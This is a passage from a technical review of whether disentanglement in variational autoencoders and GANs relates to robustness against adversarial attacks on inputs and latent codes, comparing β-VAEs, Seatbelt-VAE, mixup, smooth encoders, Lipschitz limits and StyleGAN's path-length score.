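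Their experiment fits the theory. On dSprites, raising β with a round prior did not improve disentanglement by Kim and Mnih's score, though results varied very widely across the 100 separately trained networks they averaged over. When they gave the prior a different variance in each coordinate, which breaks the symmetry, the models scored better at the same reconstruction loss. Letting the model learn those variances helped further. Raising β does not have a flat effect everywhere, since disentanglement in Vu and colleagues' models peaked at an intermediate β.

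These priors would allow a good test of whether disentanglement itself affects robustness. Researchers could attack round-prior and uneven-prior models with the same β and similar reconstruction loss, so that disentanglement varies while much of β's effect stays constant. The attack budget would have to account for the different spread of each coordinate.

Mathieu and colleagues also reply to the impossibility theorem. They argue that two codes that give the same distribution of images can score differently under the VAE objective, because the encoder's noise makes smooth, simple codes score better than convoluted ones. They accept that rotations under a round Gaussian prior are an exception. If they are right, noise can make a model more robust and, in favourable cases, also make its code simpler, so the two could occur together without either causing the other.

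### Why the axes line up anyway

β-VAEs disentangle somewhat better than they would if rotations made no difference to the objective, in which case they would succeed only by luck. This is because the usual encoder adds noise separately to each coordinate. Rotating a posterior generally makes its noise correlated across coordinates, which this kind of encoder can't output, so it can't produce some rotations.

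Restricting a variational autoencoder to uncorrelated noise encourages codes whose coordinates depend less on each other, a point Mathieu and colleagues credit partly to Rolinek and colleagues' 2019 paper, *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*. A higher β can strengthen this tendency.

The following calculation, which is original to this report, uses Kumar and Poole's approximation to work out the size of the effect for a simple example. The example is a linear decoder that stretches steps threefold in one direction and leaves them unchanged in the perpendicular direction. If the encoder's noise must be uncorrelated, Kumar and Poole's penalty on the decoder becomes ½β Σⱼ log(1 + gⱼ²/β), where gⱼ is how far the output moves when coordinate j changes by 1. The values of gⱼ² are 9 and 1 when the axes lie along the two directions, and both are 5 when the axes are rotated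 by 45 degrees. At β = 1, the penalty is 1.50 for the aligned axes and 1.79 for the rotated ones, so training favours alignment by 0.29. If the encoder could correlate its noise, the penalty would be 1.50 in both cases.

For the same decoder, this advantage grows to 0.44 at β = 4 and shrinks to 0.13 at β = 50. In a real model the gains would also change with β, so the exact numbers mean little, but they show how the pressure to align can be weaker at a very high β than at a moderate one.

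The pressure favours directions that differ in how sensitive the decoder is to them, and these need not be meaningful. For example, moving a blob sideways or upwards changes the image by about the same amount. When the decoder is equally sensitive to two directions, every rotation of them gives the same loss, so this mechanism would not select horizontal and vertical position over the two diagonals.

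### Rotating the code and nothing else

A rotation also makes it possible to isolate axis alignment. Take any trained model, rotate all of its codes, and have the decoder undo the rotation first. As in the example with a + b and a − b, this can reduce the MIG from 1 to 0. But every input still leads to the same output, so an input attack does exactly the same damage to the reconstruction. It also moves the code mean by the same Euclidean distance. (If the attacker measures success by KL divergence, the encoder's noise has to be rotated too.)

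Rotating the latent code also has no effect on latent-code attacks with a Euclidean budget. Rotation preserves lengths, so each change of length ε to the old code corresponds to a change of length ε to the new code that produces the same image. This holds for nonlinear decoders and for attacks of any size. Alignment with the factors therefore does not affect robustness to these attacks. If disentangled models differ in robustness, the difference must come from something else that changes along with the alignment, such as noise, gains or reconstruction quality.

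Other budgets do depend on the axes. This example is also original to this report and uses the same linear decoder, with gains 3 and 1. The table gives the largest distance an attacker can move the output.

| What the attacker may do | Axes aligned | Axes rotated by 45 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Change one coordinate by 1 | 3 | 2.24 |
| Make any change of Euclidean length 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Change every coordinate by up to 1 | 3.16 | 4.24 |

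In the aligned code, one coordinate controls the most sensitive direction, so an attacker who can change only one coordinate does the most damage there. In the rotated code, each coordinate moves the output partly in the sensitive direction and partly in the other, for a total movement of √(4.5 + 0.5) = 2.24.

When the attacker may change both coordinates by 1, the order reverses. In the aligned code, the attack moves the output by 3 in one direction and 1 in the other, a total distance of √10 ≈ 3.16. In the rotated code, the two changes can combine into a step of length √2 along the sensitive direction, which moves the output by 3√2 ≈ 4.24.

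For any linear decoder, rotating the aligned code cannot strengthen the one-coordinate attack or weaken the every-coordinate attack. The one-coordinate attack on the aligned code already achieves the largest gain, which no step of length 1 can exceed. For the every-coordinate attack, if the attacker chose the sign of each change at random, the average squared damage would be the sum of the squared gains under any rotation. In the aligned code, every corner of the permitted cube does exactly that much squared damage. A rotated code has the same average, so at least one of its corners must do as much or more.

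The differences are larger in longer codes. In a ten-coordinate code with gain 3 in one direction and gain 1 in the other nine, the one-coordinate attack moves the output by 3 if the code is aligned and by 1.34 if the sensitive direction is spread evenly over all ten axes. The every-coordinate attack moves the output by 4.24 in the aligned code and by 9.49 in the spread one.

Disentanglement can therefore reduce robustness, have no effect on it or improve it, depending on the perturbation budget. The first row of the table describes someone who can move one slider in an editing tool. The second fits an interfering signal with limited power. The third could describe a receiver that checks each number in the code separately and accepts a small deviation in each.

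Lu and Chen's description of their attack fits either a Euclidean budget or separate clipping of each coordinate. Under a Euclidean budget, better alignment should have made no difference to the worst-case damage. Under separate clipping, it should have made the models harder to damage, at least where the decoder is roughly linear. Either way, alignment does not explain the fall in robustness that they reported at high β.

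### Checking the score against the attack

Willetts and colleagues directly tested whether disentanglement is linked to robustness against input attacks. They trained β-TCVAEs on 3D Faces and Chairs, using six values of β between 1 and 10 and either 8 or 32 latent dimensions, and plotted each model's MIG against the attacker's final loss. They found no "simple correspondence" between MIG and loss. In the main text, they make the stronger claim that the gains in robustness are not generally due to any noticeable improvement in disentanglement.

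The plot supports that reading but can't establish it. Willetts and colleagues give no correlation coefficient, and β varies along with both disentanglement and robustness. The scatter could look much the same if β raised robustness through noise and disentanglement also had a small effect of its own. Still, a strong relationship would probably have shown up in the plot, and they didn't find one.

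They attribute the robustness to wider posteriors, which fill gaps in the aggregate posterior. These gaps are regions that no training image's posterior reaches. Training places no constraint on the decoder's output there, and an attacker can try to push codes into them.

A penalty on total correlation also tends to fill gaps between the codes, because most gaps make the coordinates depend on each other. If a two-dimensional cloud of codes has a gap in the middle, knowing that one coordinate is near the centre rules out central values of the other. Making the coordinates independent removes the gap, unless it lies along the axes. On CelebA at β = 10, the width of the β-VAE's posteriors levelled off, while the width of the β-TCVAE's posteriors varied over a broader range, including higher values.

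On this account, independence matters because it changes how the codes fill the latent space, and whether each coordinate represents something recognisable makes no difference.

A cleaner test would hold β fixed and compare models trained with different random seeds. Locatello and colleagues released more than 10,000 of their trained models, so much of the training is already done. Someone could attack the 50 models that share a method, dataset and regularization strength, and check whether the more disentangled ones are more robust. Differences in β could not cause a correlation within such a group, but differences in reconstruction quality could, so those would have to be measured too.

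### Models that receive the true factors

*Enhancing Interpretability in Generative Modeling* measured both disentanglement and robustness to input attacks, and its results suggest that the two are linked. The main experiment used 16,384 simulated telescope images of galaxies. Each image depends on five known parameters: the galaxy's brightness and radius, two components of the distortion that gravity causes, and the telescope's blur.

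The β-VAE in the comparison was trained only on the images. Aux-VAE also received the parameters during training. It reserves one latent coordinate for each supplied parameter, and a penalty encourages that coordinate to correlate with its own parameter and with none of the others. IDVAE trains a second VAE on the parameters and uses what that model learns to guide the VAE trained on the images.

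The study introduces the Linear Disentanglement Score (LDS). For each parameter, it divides the largest correlation with any coordinate by the sum of the absolute correlations with all of them, then averages over parameters. When the models received all five parameters, the scores were as follows.

| Model | LDS | SAP |
|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| IDVAE | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Aux-VAE | 0.88 | 0.81 |

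The β-VAE, which has the lowest scores, also degraded most under the fast gradient sign attack. The study measured degradation by the SSIM between 1,000 input images and their reconstructions after the attack, and it shows the results only as box plots.

This is weak evidence that disentanglement caused the difference. The three models had different training objectives, and only two had access to the true parameters. The β-VAE used β = 10 and Aux-VAE used β = 5. The researchers also chose the settings partly by their LDS. Aux-VAE's penalty trains the correlations that the LDS measures, so its high score was expected.

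Like SAP, the LDS can miss cases where one coordinate captures several factors, although the study presents it as an improvement on SAP. A coordinate that correlates with two parameters gets a perfect score for both if no other coordinate correlates with either.

One result within the study suggests that the extra information mattered more than the disentanglement. In a third test case, Aux-VAE and IDVAE received only the brightness and the blur. Aux-VAE still reached an LDS of 0.81, close to its score with all five parameters, yet both models performed relatively poorly under attack. The researchers themselves take this as a sign that comprehensive information about the factors is important for robustness. (The comparison isn't exact, because the LDS covers only the parameters that the model received.)

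The study also fits poorly with the idea that overlap explains all of the robustness. Aux-VAE's prior for each reserved coordinate is centred on the true parameter and has variance 1/n, where n is the number of training examples. With about 11,000 training images, the standard deviation is roughly 0.01, for parameters scaled between 0 and 1. The images are about 0.15 apart on average in the space of the five parameters, so their posteriors hardly overlap if they come close to this prior. In that case, the robustness must have another source. Perhaps tying the code to physical quantities trained the encoder to ignore pixel changes that don't affect them.

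A further experiment added Gaussian noise to Aux-VAE's latent code. When the model received all five parameters, noise in the reserved coordinates spoiled the reconstructions, while noise in the remaining coordinates had no visible effect. When it received only the brightness and the blur, the remaining coordinates became highly sensitive because they now carried most of the information about the galaxy. Latent sensitivity therefore depended on where the model stored its information. However, the experiment used random noise and did not test the β-VAE, so it doesn't show which model would best withstand a latent-code attack.

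## Which training choices change latent robustness?

Apart from the experiment on β, Lu and Chen used latent-code attacks to compare random with deterministic codes, to compare three regularisers, and to test a decoder trained on attacked codes. Most other methods for making autoencoders robust come from work on input attacks. Some of them should also protect the decoder, while others don't affect it or could make it more fragile.

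### Random or deterministic codes

Lu and Chen built a deterministic version of each of two VAEs. Its encoder outputs the code itself instead of a mean and a standard deviation, and the training objective stays the same. They attacked both versions of each VAE with the all-black target and scored them by area, as in the β experiment, where a larger area means greater robustness.

| Dataset | Regulariser | LPIPS area, random → deterministic | SSIM area, random → deterministic |
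|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | MMD | 0.0431 → 0.0490 (+14%) | 0.1830 → 0.2034 (+11%) |
| MNIST | Shapiro–Wilk | 0.0432 → 0.0489 (+13%) | 0.1833 → 0.2033 (+11%) |
| Fashion-MNIST | MMD | 0.0329 → 0.0339 (+3%) | 0.1679 → 0.1697 (+1%) |
| Fashion-MNIST | Shapiro–Wilk | 0.0316 → 0.0334 (+6%) | 0.1653 → 0.1659 (+0.4%) |
| CelebA | MMD | 0.0375 → 0.0376 (+0.3%) | 0.2243 → 0.2252 (+0.4%) |
| CelebA | Shapiro–Wilk | 0.0366 → 0.0370 (+1%) | 0.2228 → 0.2231 (+0.1%) |

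The deterministic model does better in all six pairs. If the choice made no difference and the pairs were independent, this would have a 1 in 64 chance of happening, so the direction is fairly credible even without repeated training runs. The size of the advantage is less certain, because it nearly vanishes on CelebA. Lu and Chen link the narrowing gap to the increasing length of the code, but the images also got harder, and either change could be responsible.

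The result is surprising, because noise in training penalises a sensitive decoder. Li and colleagues found that decoders become fragile when the noise nearly vanishes. The random and deterministic models in each pair may have differed less than their names suggest. The KL penalty applies to each image's posterior separately and rises when the posterior gets narrow. In Lu and Chen's formulation, the other two penalties depend only on a whole batch of codes, which can look Gaussian without any noise. Under these penalties, noise makes reconstruction harder and brings little benefit, so training would tend to shrink it and the random model would become more like the deterministic one. That would fit the tiny differences on CelebA, though not the larger ones on MNIST.

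The comparison doesn't include a deterministic version of the ordinary VAE. Such a version couldn't use the same objective, because the KL penalty becomes infinite at σ = 0. The experiment therefore doesn't cover the class of models that includes the β-VAE and β-TCVAE.

If the noise did survive, the fixed attack budget ε favours the deterministic models. A regulariser that gives the sampled codes a variance of 1 leaves their means with a variance below 1, because the noise supplies the rest. The codes of a deterministic model have a variance of 1 themselves, so the same ε is smaller relative to their spread.

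In the linear model, the way damage is scored can change which decoder looks more robust. In a direction where the data have variance v = 2, with βν = 0.5, the VAE's decoder has a gain of √(v − βν) = 1.22. A deterministic decoder that rebuilds the data perfectly from codes of variance 1 needs a gain of √v = 1.41. A latent-code attack of size 1 therefore does more absolute damage to the deterministic model, but less damage relative to the spread of the clean reconstructions (1 standard deviation instead of 1.15).

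There is also a way of scoring in which the two models tie. Suppose the attack starts from a sampled code, moves it by 1 with a random sign, and the experimenter compares the output with the original input. The VAE's expected squared error then has three parts:

- detail that the model has lost: (βν)²/v
- encoder noise: βν(v − βν)/v
- the attack: v − βν

These errors add up to exactly v for any β. The deterministic model has only the third kind of error, which also equals v. Lu and Chen don't say whether they attacked means or sampled codes, so their ranking could partly depend on this choice. They did not measure disentanglement in these models or attack the models through their inputs.

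### The choice of regulariser

The two alternatives to the KL penalty both push the codes towards a Gaussian. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares a batch of codes with a batch of Gaussian draws. It uses a kernel k, a function that is large when two points are close together:

MMD² = E[k(z, z′)] + E[k(s, s′)] − 2E[k(z, s)],

where z and z′ are codes and s and s′ are Gaussian draws. With a suitable kernel, it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The Shapiro–Wilk test instead yields a statistic W, which is close to 1 when the sorted values of a sample are spaced as a Gaussian's would be. Training minimises 1 − W.

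Lu and Chen attacked models with all three penalties and obtained these areas:

| Regulariser | MNIST: LPIPS, SSIM | Fashion-MNIST: LPIPS, SSIM | CelebA: LPIPS, SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 0.098, 0.378 | 0.098, 0.259 | 0.134, 0.433 |
| MMD | 0.069, 0.305 | 0.115, 0.260 | 0.115, 0.438 |
| Shapiro–Wilk | 0.129, 0.514 | 0.098, 0.262 | 0.122, 0.435 |

On MNIST, the Shapiro–Wilk model is clearly the best and the MMD model is the worst. This order doesn't hold on the other datasets. MMD has the best LPIPS area on Fashion-MNIST and KL has the best on CelebA, while the SSIM areas on these two datasets differ by at most 0.005.

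Even the lead on MNIST may simply reflect the scale of the codes. Multiplying every value in a sample by the same number doesn't change the classical Shapiro–Wilk statistic W, so a penalty on 1 − W doesn't constrain the scale of the codes. Lu and Chen use an extension of the test, which may behave differently. If it shares this property, the codes could have spread out during training, which would make an attack with ε = 1 relatively small.

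On all three datasets, the MMD and Shapiro–Wilk models have much lower areas in the paired experiment than in the other one. Lu and Chen may have used a shorter range of attack sizes in the paired experiment. That would explain the lower areas, and also why the two MNIST models are almost equal there but far apart in the other experiment, since models tend to look alike when attacks have barely damaged them. In that case, the Shapiro–Wilk model's advantage appears only under stronger attacks. But if Lu and Chen retrained the models between the experiments, the advantage may have been luck.

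### Training the decoder on attacked codes

Adversarial training, in which a model learns from attacked examples, is a standard defence for classifiers. Lu and Chen adapted it to the latent code:

1. Encode and decode a batch of images, and update both networks with the usual loss.
2. Draw a new code for each image from its posterior.
3. Run an untargeted PGD attack on these codes, with SSIM as the measure of how far the output moves.
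4. Decode the attacked codes, and update only the decoder to reduce the squared error between its output and the original images.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, then move on to the next batch.

An adversarial perturbation differs from the noise in an ordinary VAE because the attacker picks its direction. Noise adds about σ² Σⱼ wⱼ² to the expected squared error, where the wⱼ are the decoder gains, while a worst-case step of length ε adds about ε² times the largest wⱼ². So adversarial training penalizes the decoder's gain in its most sensitive direction.

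The pressure was probably weak here because Lu and Chen trained with ε = 0.05. In a ten-dimensional code with a gain of 3 in one direction and 1 in the others, noise of 0.1 in each coordinate adds 0.18 to the squared error, while an attack of length 0.05 adds only 0.02. An attack would need a length of about 0.14 to add as much error as the noise.

Lu and Chen then compared the adversarially trained model with an ordinarily trained one under a targeted attack. Adversarial training made the model clearly more robust as measured by LPIPS. Measured by SSIM, it helped against small attacks but did worse than ordinary training against large ones, which they attribute to the small training budget. Encouragingly, the protection carried over from untargeted attacks in training to a targeted attack in the test.

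The adversarially trained decoder receives several extra updates for every batch, so part of its improvement could come from longer training. The missing control is an ordinary decoder given the same number of extra updates, on unattacked or randomly displaced codes.

A larger training budget is the obvious next step, but it can add only so much robustness. If the codes of two different images lie less than 2ε apart, an attacker can move both to the same point, where the decoder can only output a compromise between the images. Two random codes from a ten-dimensional Gaussian prior are typically about 4.5 apart, but with tens of thousands of training images the closest pairs will be much nearer. Similarly, Lu and Chen suggest that decoders with high latent robustness tend to generate more uniform samples, and they propose studying a trade-off between robustness and diversity in future work.

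The encoder could also undo some of the benefit. It is not involved in step 4, but it adapts to the new decoder at the next ordinary update. If the decoder has become less sensitive, the encoder may need a higher gain to compensate, which could make input attacks easier. Lu and Chen did not test input attacks on this model.

### Adding layers of codes

Willetts and colleagues designed the Seatbelt-VAE for input attacks. It has L layers of codes, z¹ to zᴸ. The encoder computes z¹ from the image and each further layer from the image and the layer before it. The generative side of the model is

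p(x, z¹, …, zᴸ) = p(x|z¹, …, zᴸ) · p(z¹|z²) · … · p(zᴸ⁻¹|zᴸ) · p(zᴸ),

and training maximises

evidence lower bound − (β − 1) · TC(zᴸ),

where TC(zᴸ) is the total correlation of the top layer. With a single layer, this is the β-TCVAE.

The important feature of the Seatbelt-VAE is that the image depends directly on every latent layer. Willetts and colleagues first tried a simpler chain, where only z¹ feeds the image directly and the other layers act through it. Penalising the total correlation in that model did not bring the robustness they had seen with one layer, and they suspect this is because an attacker only has to control z¹. When all layers feed the image directly, the attacker has to bring all of them close to the target's codes. Their attack on the Seatbelt-VAE therefore adds up the divergences from the target over all layers, and it worked slightly better than attacks on the top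 or bottom layer alone.

On Chairs and 3D Faces, the attacker's loss was about ten million times higher at the largest β and depth. This ratio doesn't measure how much harder the model was to fool, because the KL divergence between two narrow Gaussians can be enormous (means 1 apart with a standard deviation of 0.001 give 500,000), and the loss sums more of these terms when there are more layers. Over the same range, the negative log-probability of the target image given the attacked code only doubled. Because the decoder's Gaussian noise is fixed, this log-probability depends on the squared pixel error, so it better reflects how much the picture changed.

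Another reason to distrust the loss is that the search may fail to minimize it. An attacker can always replace the image with the target, which makes the divergences zero and leaves a loss of λ‖xₜ − x‖. The smallest λ in these experiments was about one millionth, so this solution gives a loss close to zero against any model. A high loss at that λ therefore means the search missed a solution that certainly exists. Willetts and colleagues report that the search never moved far from the original image in their visual examples. They take this as a sign of robustness, but it may also mean that the search got stuck. Older attacks were much weaker than GRILL on NVAE, which also has many layers of codes.

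The classifier results are easier to interpret. Classification accuracy from the attacked codes was 0.57 on SVHN and 0.39 on CIFAR-10 for the Seatbelt-VAE, compared with 0.46 and 0.26 for the β-TCVAE. On SVHN, most of this lead existed before the attack. The clean accuracies were 0.78 and 0.69, and the attack lowered them by almost the same amount (0.21 and 0.23). The evidence that the extra layers improve robustness is stronger on CIFAR-10, where the two models had about the same clean accuracy, but the attack lowered it by 0.09 for the Seatbelt-VAE and 0.23 for the β-TCVAE.

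The Seatbelt-VAE also reconstructed data better than the β-TCVAE. Its evidence lower bound fell more slowly as β rose, and on CelebA a four-layer model with β = 20 kept facial features that the β-TCVAE lost. Willetts and colleagues measured disentanglement only for the β-TCVAE. In their four-layer Seatbelt-VAEs for Chairs and 3D Faces, the total correlation penalty applies to only six of the 90 latent coordinates, those in the top layer.

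The feature that helps against input attacks could hurt against latent-code attacks. An attacker on the channel can alter any layer, and the decoder's Jacobian is the block matrix [J¹ … Jᴸ], whose largest gain is at least that of any single block. If two layers can each move the output in the same direction with a gain of 3, a joint change of length 1 can move it by 3√2, or about 4.2. Training may well produce smaller gains in each layer to compensate, but Willetts and colleagues did not attack the codes directly.

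### Blending pairs of images

Khan and Storkey's alternative to a high β is mixup training. They take two training images and their codes and blend both in the same proportion:

zₘ = αzᵢ + (1 − α)zⱼ, xₘ = αxᵢ + (1 − α)xⱼ.

They then add a penalty to the VAE objective:

‖zₘ − enc(xₘ)‖ + ‖dec(zₘ) − xₘ‖.

The first term trains the encoder to map a blended image to the blended code, and the second trains the decoder to do the reverse. The blending weight α is drawn from a Beta(½, ½) distribution, which favours values near 0 and 1, so about 41% of the blends are at least nine tenths one image.

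On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, mixup lowered the encoder's largest gain. Some of this could again come from smaller codes, since the first term of the penalty shrinks with them. Khan and Storkey say that reconstruction also improved, but they show only sample images, without a score. They also caution that mixup isn't guaranteed to fill every empty region of the code space.

They present the second term as a defence for the input, but it also targets the weakness that a latent-code attacker exploits. Suppose two digits are 10 units apart in pixel space and their codes are 2 apart. If the decoder changes one digit into the other within the middle tenth of the path, its gain there (pixel change per unit of code change) is 50. Mixup trains the decoder to spread the change evenly, which gives a gain of 5, the lowest possible peak on that path. If sharp boundaries between clusters explain Lu and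 Chen's result, mixup would be a natural remedy.

Mixup may reduce disentanglement, however. In the blob images of Burgess and colleagues, a disentangled code has one coordinate for horizontal position. Halfway between the codes for "left" and "right", the decoder should draw one blob in the middle, but mixup trains it to draw two faint blobs, one on each side. Blending pixels suits factors such as brightness, where pixel values change in proportion to the factor, but it works against disentangling factors that move objects. Measuring the mutual information gap (MIG) with and without mixup on images of moving shapes would show how serious this conflict is.

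### Smoothing the encoder

Cemgil, Ghaisas and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarially Robust Representations with Smooth Encoders*, argue that the encoder is the main source of fragility in a VAE. The objective depends on the encoder's output only at the training images. In a small discrete example, they show that the encoder's output for any input missing from the dataset stays at its random starting value. The decoder in the same example was smooth, and they believe this is typical of VAEs.

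Their remedy gives the encoder some guidance between the training images. For each image x, they run a PGD attack to find the nearby image x′ whose posterior differs most from that of x. They then penalise a version of the Wasserstein distance between the two posteriors. In its basic squared form, for Gaussians with uncorrelated coordinates, this is

‖μ(x) − μ(x′)‖² + ‖σ(x) − σ(x′)‖².

The decoder is not trained to reconstruct x′, so for any given encoder, the decoder's gradient is the same as in an ordinary VAE. The decoder can still change indirectly, because it now receives different codes from the encoder. Latent robustness could fall if the encoder becomes smoother by moving the codes of real images closer together, but not if it only learns to ignore pixel changes that never occur in real images. Cemgil and colleagues did not attack the code directly.

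The input attacks targeted simple classifiers trained on the codes of CelebA faces to recognise 17 attributes. With an ordinary VAE, accuracy under attack fell to 0% for every attribute. With the smooth encoder, it averaged 43%, while accuracy without an attack hardly changed. Accuracy under attack ranged from 86.5% for baldness and 84.4% for moustaches down to 1.1% for smiling, 0.7% for gender and 0.6% for lipstick. Part of this range reflects how common the attributes are. Few people in CelebA are bald, so a classifier that always predicted "not bald" would score very well, and no attack could change its prediction. On attributes that split the dataset more evenly, such as smiling and gender, the smooth encoder gave almost no protection.

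In 2022, Saseendran, Skubch and colleagues, in *Trading off Image Quality for Robustness is not Necessary*, combined a similar idea with deterministic codes. They replace the single Gaussian prior with a mixture of several, so that similar images can cluster together. During training they attack each image with one gradient step that moves its code as far as possible. They then train the clean and attacked codes to follow the same mixture and to be strongly correlated. A parameter α sets the target correlation. If both sets of codes have the same mean and covariance Σ, the average squared distance between a clean code and its attacked version is

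2(1 − α) · tr(Σ),

so α = 1 would make the two identical and α = 0.95 leaves them about a third of a standard deviation apart in each coordinate.

Saseendran and colleagues compared this model with several others under a maximum damage attack on the input. The table shows their MNIST results. The score is multi-scale SSIM, where higher means less damage. The attack budgets are Euclidean distances in pixel space. The last column gives the FID of newly generated images, where lower is better.

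| Model | Budget 1 | Budget 3 | Budget 5 | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 0.64 | 0.27 | 0.08 | 43.2 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.73 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 45.6 |
| Lipschitz-VAE | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 59.5 |
| Smooth encoder | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 47.3 |
| Deterministic codes with a mixture prior | 0.75 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 38.9 |
| The same, with attacked images in training | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 40.2 |
| The same, with clean and attacked codes correlated | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 39.4 |

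Deterministic codes and the mixture prior together bring the model only to the level of a β-TCVAE. Most of the remaining improvement comes from training on attacked images and tying their codes to those of the clean images. So these results give little evidence that deterministic codes are a strong defence on their own. On CelebA, the smooth encoder did nearly as well as the full model at the largest budget (0.76 against 0.80), but its FID was much worse (72.7 against 52.0).

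Saseendran and colleagues use "deterministic" more loosely than Lu and Chen do. Their encoder outputs a single code, but they add Gaussian noise of variance 1 to it before decoding. The decoder is therefore always trained on displaced codes, and the model can't learn to shrink the noise as a VAE's encoder can. This should help latent robustness, depending on how far apart the mixture's components are relative to the noise, but they tested only input attacks.

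### Limiting the decoder's gain

The most direct protection against latent-code attacks is a limit on how fast the decoder's output can change. A function f has Lipschitz constant M if

‖f(a) − f(b)‖ ≤ M‖a − b‖

for all a and b. If the decoder has Lipschitz constant M, no latent-code attack of Euclidean length ε can move its output by more than Mε. This holds for attacks of every size and for methods that nobody has invented yet. For example, a typical MNIST digit is about 9 units from an all-black image in pixel space. With M = 5, an attacker who wants to erase it completely has to move the code by at least 1.8.

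*Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders* limits the Lipschitz constants of both the encoder and the decoder. Limiting both stops a model from making its decoder look less sensitive by spreading out its codes. If a model reconstructs every image perfectly, the decoder's constant must be at least the distance between any two images divided by the distance between their codes. Setting the limits too low therefore forces reconstruction errors.

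Saseendran and colleagues found that the Lipschitz-VAE resisted input attacks on MNIST about as well as the β-TCVAE and had the worst FID of all the models on each of the four datasets. But testing against known attacks does not measure the model's robustness guarantee, which is the main reason to use it. Saseendran and colleagues were also comparing it with a competing method of their own, and they did not test latent-code attacks.

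A softer alternative is to penalise the decoder's Jacobian during training. Whether this also affects disentanglement depends on the form of the penalty. Rotating the latent axes can change the sum of the Jacobian's absolute entries but not the sum of its squared entries. For example, if a decoder has two latent directions that each affect a different pixel, with gains of 3 and 1, the absolute entries add up to 4 when the latent axes are aligned with those directions and 5.66 after a rotation of 45 degrees. The squared entries add up to 10 in both cases.

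Penalising the sum of the absolute entries of the decoder's Jacobian favours latent axes that align with individual factors, at least when different factors affect different pixels. It also limits the damage from latent-code attacks, because the decoder's largest gain cannot exceed this sum. In principle, one penalty could therefore improve both disentanglement and latent robustness. Rhodes and Lee proposed a Jacobian penalty in 2021 that also aims at disentanglement. Testing whether it improves robustness in practice would require attacking the latent codes of a model trained with it, using a budget scaled to the codes' spread, and measuring how much reconstruction degrades.

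More recent work, including the 2025 study of Aux-VAE and Li and colleagues' 2026 study of latent diffusion, has tested only random changes to the code. These tests measure the decoder's average sensitivity and can miss the direction in which it is most sensitive. In the ten-number code with one gain of 3 and nine gains of 1, a random step of length 1 typically moves the output by about 1.3, while the worst step of that length moves it by 3. A training method could reduce the typical movement without changing the worst case.

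### Results on all four measures

In this table, "untested" means that the works named in the row report no test of that property.

| Training choice | Latent robustness | Input robustness | Reconstruction | Disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic codes (Lu and Chen) | Better by 11–14% on MNIST and about 1% or less on CelebA | Untested | No separate score | Untested |
| KL, MMD or Shapiro–Wilk penalty (Lu and Chen) | Order changes with the dataset | Untested | No separate score | Untested |
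| Decoder training on attacked codes (Lu and Chen) | Better against small attacks; worse against large ones by SSIM | Untested | No separate score | Untested |
| Several layers of codes (Willetts and colleagues) | Untested | Better, though the attack may have got stuck | Better than the β-TCVAE | Untested |
| Mixup (Khan and Storkey) | Untested | Lower encoder gain | Sample images only | Untested |
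| Smooth encoder (Cemgil and colleagues) | Untested | Much better for some attributes, hardly at all for others | Generated images slightly worse than the VAE's in a later comparison | Untested |
| Deterministic codes with a mixture prior and attacked images (Saseendran and colleagues) | Untested | Better | Generated images better than the VAE's | Untested |
| Lipschitz limits on both networks | Guaranteed bound; no direct attack in the comparison above | Similar to the β-TCVAE on MNIST | Generated images worse than the VAE's | Untested |
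| Penalty on the absolute entries of the decoder's Jacobian | Limits the largest gain in theory; no known test | No known test | Should suffer if the penalty is heavy | Favours aligned axes in theory |

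## Does the trade-off appear in GANs and latent diffusion models?

The studies discussed here can't show whether the trade-off exists in GANs or latent diffusion models, because none of them both measures disentanglement and deliberately attacks a generator's or decoder's output through its latent code. Most of them disturb the code at random and don't measure disentanglement. The exception is a 2018 study of a GAN, in which training that made the generator more tolerant of mixed codes also worsened one of its disentanglement scores.

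### A generator with two latent spaces

A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator to turn random codes into images and a discriminator to distinguish those images from real ones. ("Adversarial" refers to the competition between the two networks, not to attacks.) A GAN has no encoder, so there is no input image to attack. But anyone who can alter the code can attack the generator in the same way as a VAE's decoder.

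*A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Karras, Laine and Aila, 2018) introduced StyleGAN, which has two latent spaces. The first, Z, holds random codes of 512 numbers from a fixed distribution. A mapping network turns each code into a vector of 512 numbers in the second space, W, and the rest of the generator builds the image from that vector.

The fixed distribution of Z causes some entanglement. If the training photographs include no long-haired men, Z can't have a region for them, so the directions for hair length and masculinity have to curve around the missing combination. W has no fixed distribution, so the mapping network can straighten these directions.

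### Perceptual path length

The disentanglement scores available at the time needed an encoder, so Karras and colleagues devised one that doesn't. They draw two random codes, move a tiny step along the path between them, and measure how much the image changes:

path length = average of d( G(zₜ), G(zₜ₊ₕ) ) / h².

Here G is the generator, zₜ is the point a fraction t of the way from one code to the other, and h is one ten-thousandth of the path. The distance d works like LPIPS, using activations of the classifier VGG16. The formula divides by h² because d is quadratic, so doubling the change quadruples the distance. They averaged over 100,000 samples. A low value means the image changes little per step, which they treat as a sign of disentanglement.

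For steps this small, the path length is the average squared speed at which the image's features move. Its minimum is therefore the squared distance between the features of the two end images, reached only if the features move in a straight line at a constant speed. If all the change happens within one tenth of the path, the speed there is ten times that constant speed, and the path length is 0.1 × 10² = 10 times the minimum.

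The score has two advantages over Lu and Chen's test. It doesn't depend on the scale of the codes, because the step is a fraction of the distance between two codes. It also doesn't require known factors. *Encouraging Disentangled and Convex Representation with Controllable Interpolation Regularization* (2021) also applies the score to the decoders of autoencoders, so researchers could compute it for models trained on MNIST.

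However, path length doesn't measure whether each factor has its own coordinate. If any invertible matrix mixes the coordinates of W and the generator undoes the mixing, straight paths stay straight and the images along them don't change. So a code that stores (a + b, a − b) gets the same path length as one that stores (a, b). Karras and colleagues ask only that each factor have its own linear subspace, which needn't line up with the axes.

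### What the two spaces scored

Karras and colleagues also measured linear separability. They trained classifiers to label generated faces with 40 attributes, such as gender, and tested how well a flat boundary in the latent space could reproduce each label. Lower values are better for both scores. These are their results on FFHQ, a dataset of 70,000 face photographs.

| Generator | Space | Path length, whole path | Path length, ends only | Separability |
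|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional, no mapping network | Z | 412.0 | 415.3 | 10.78 |
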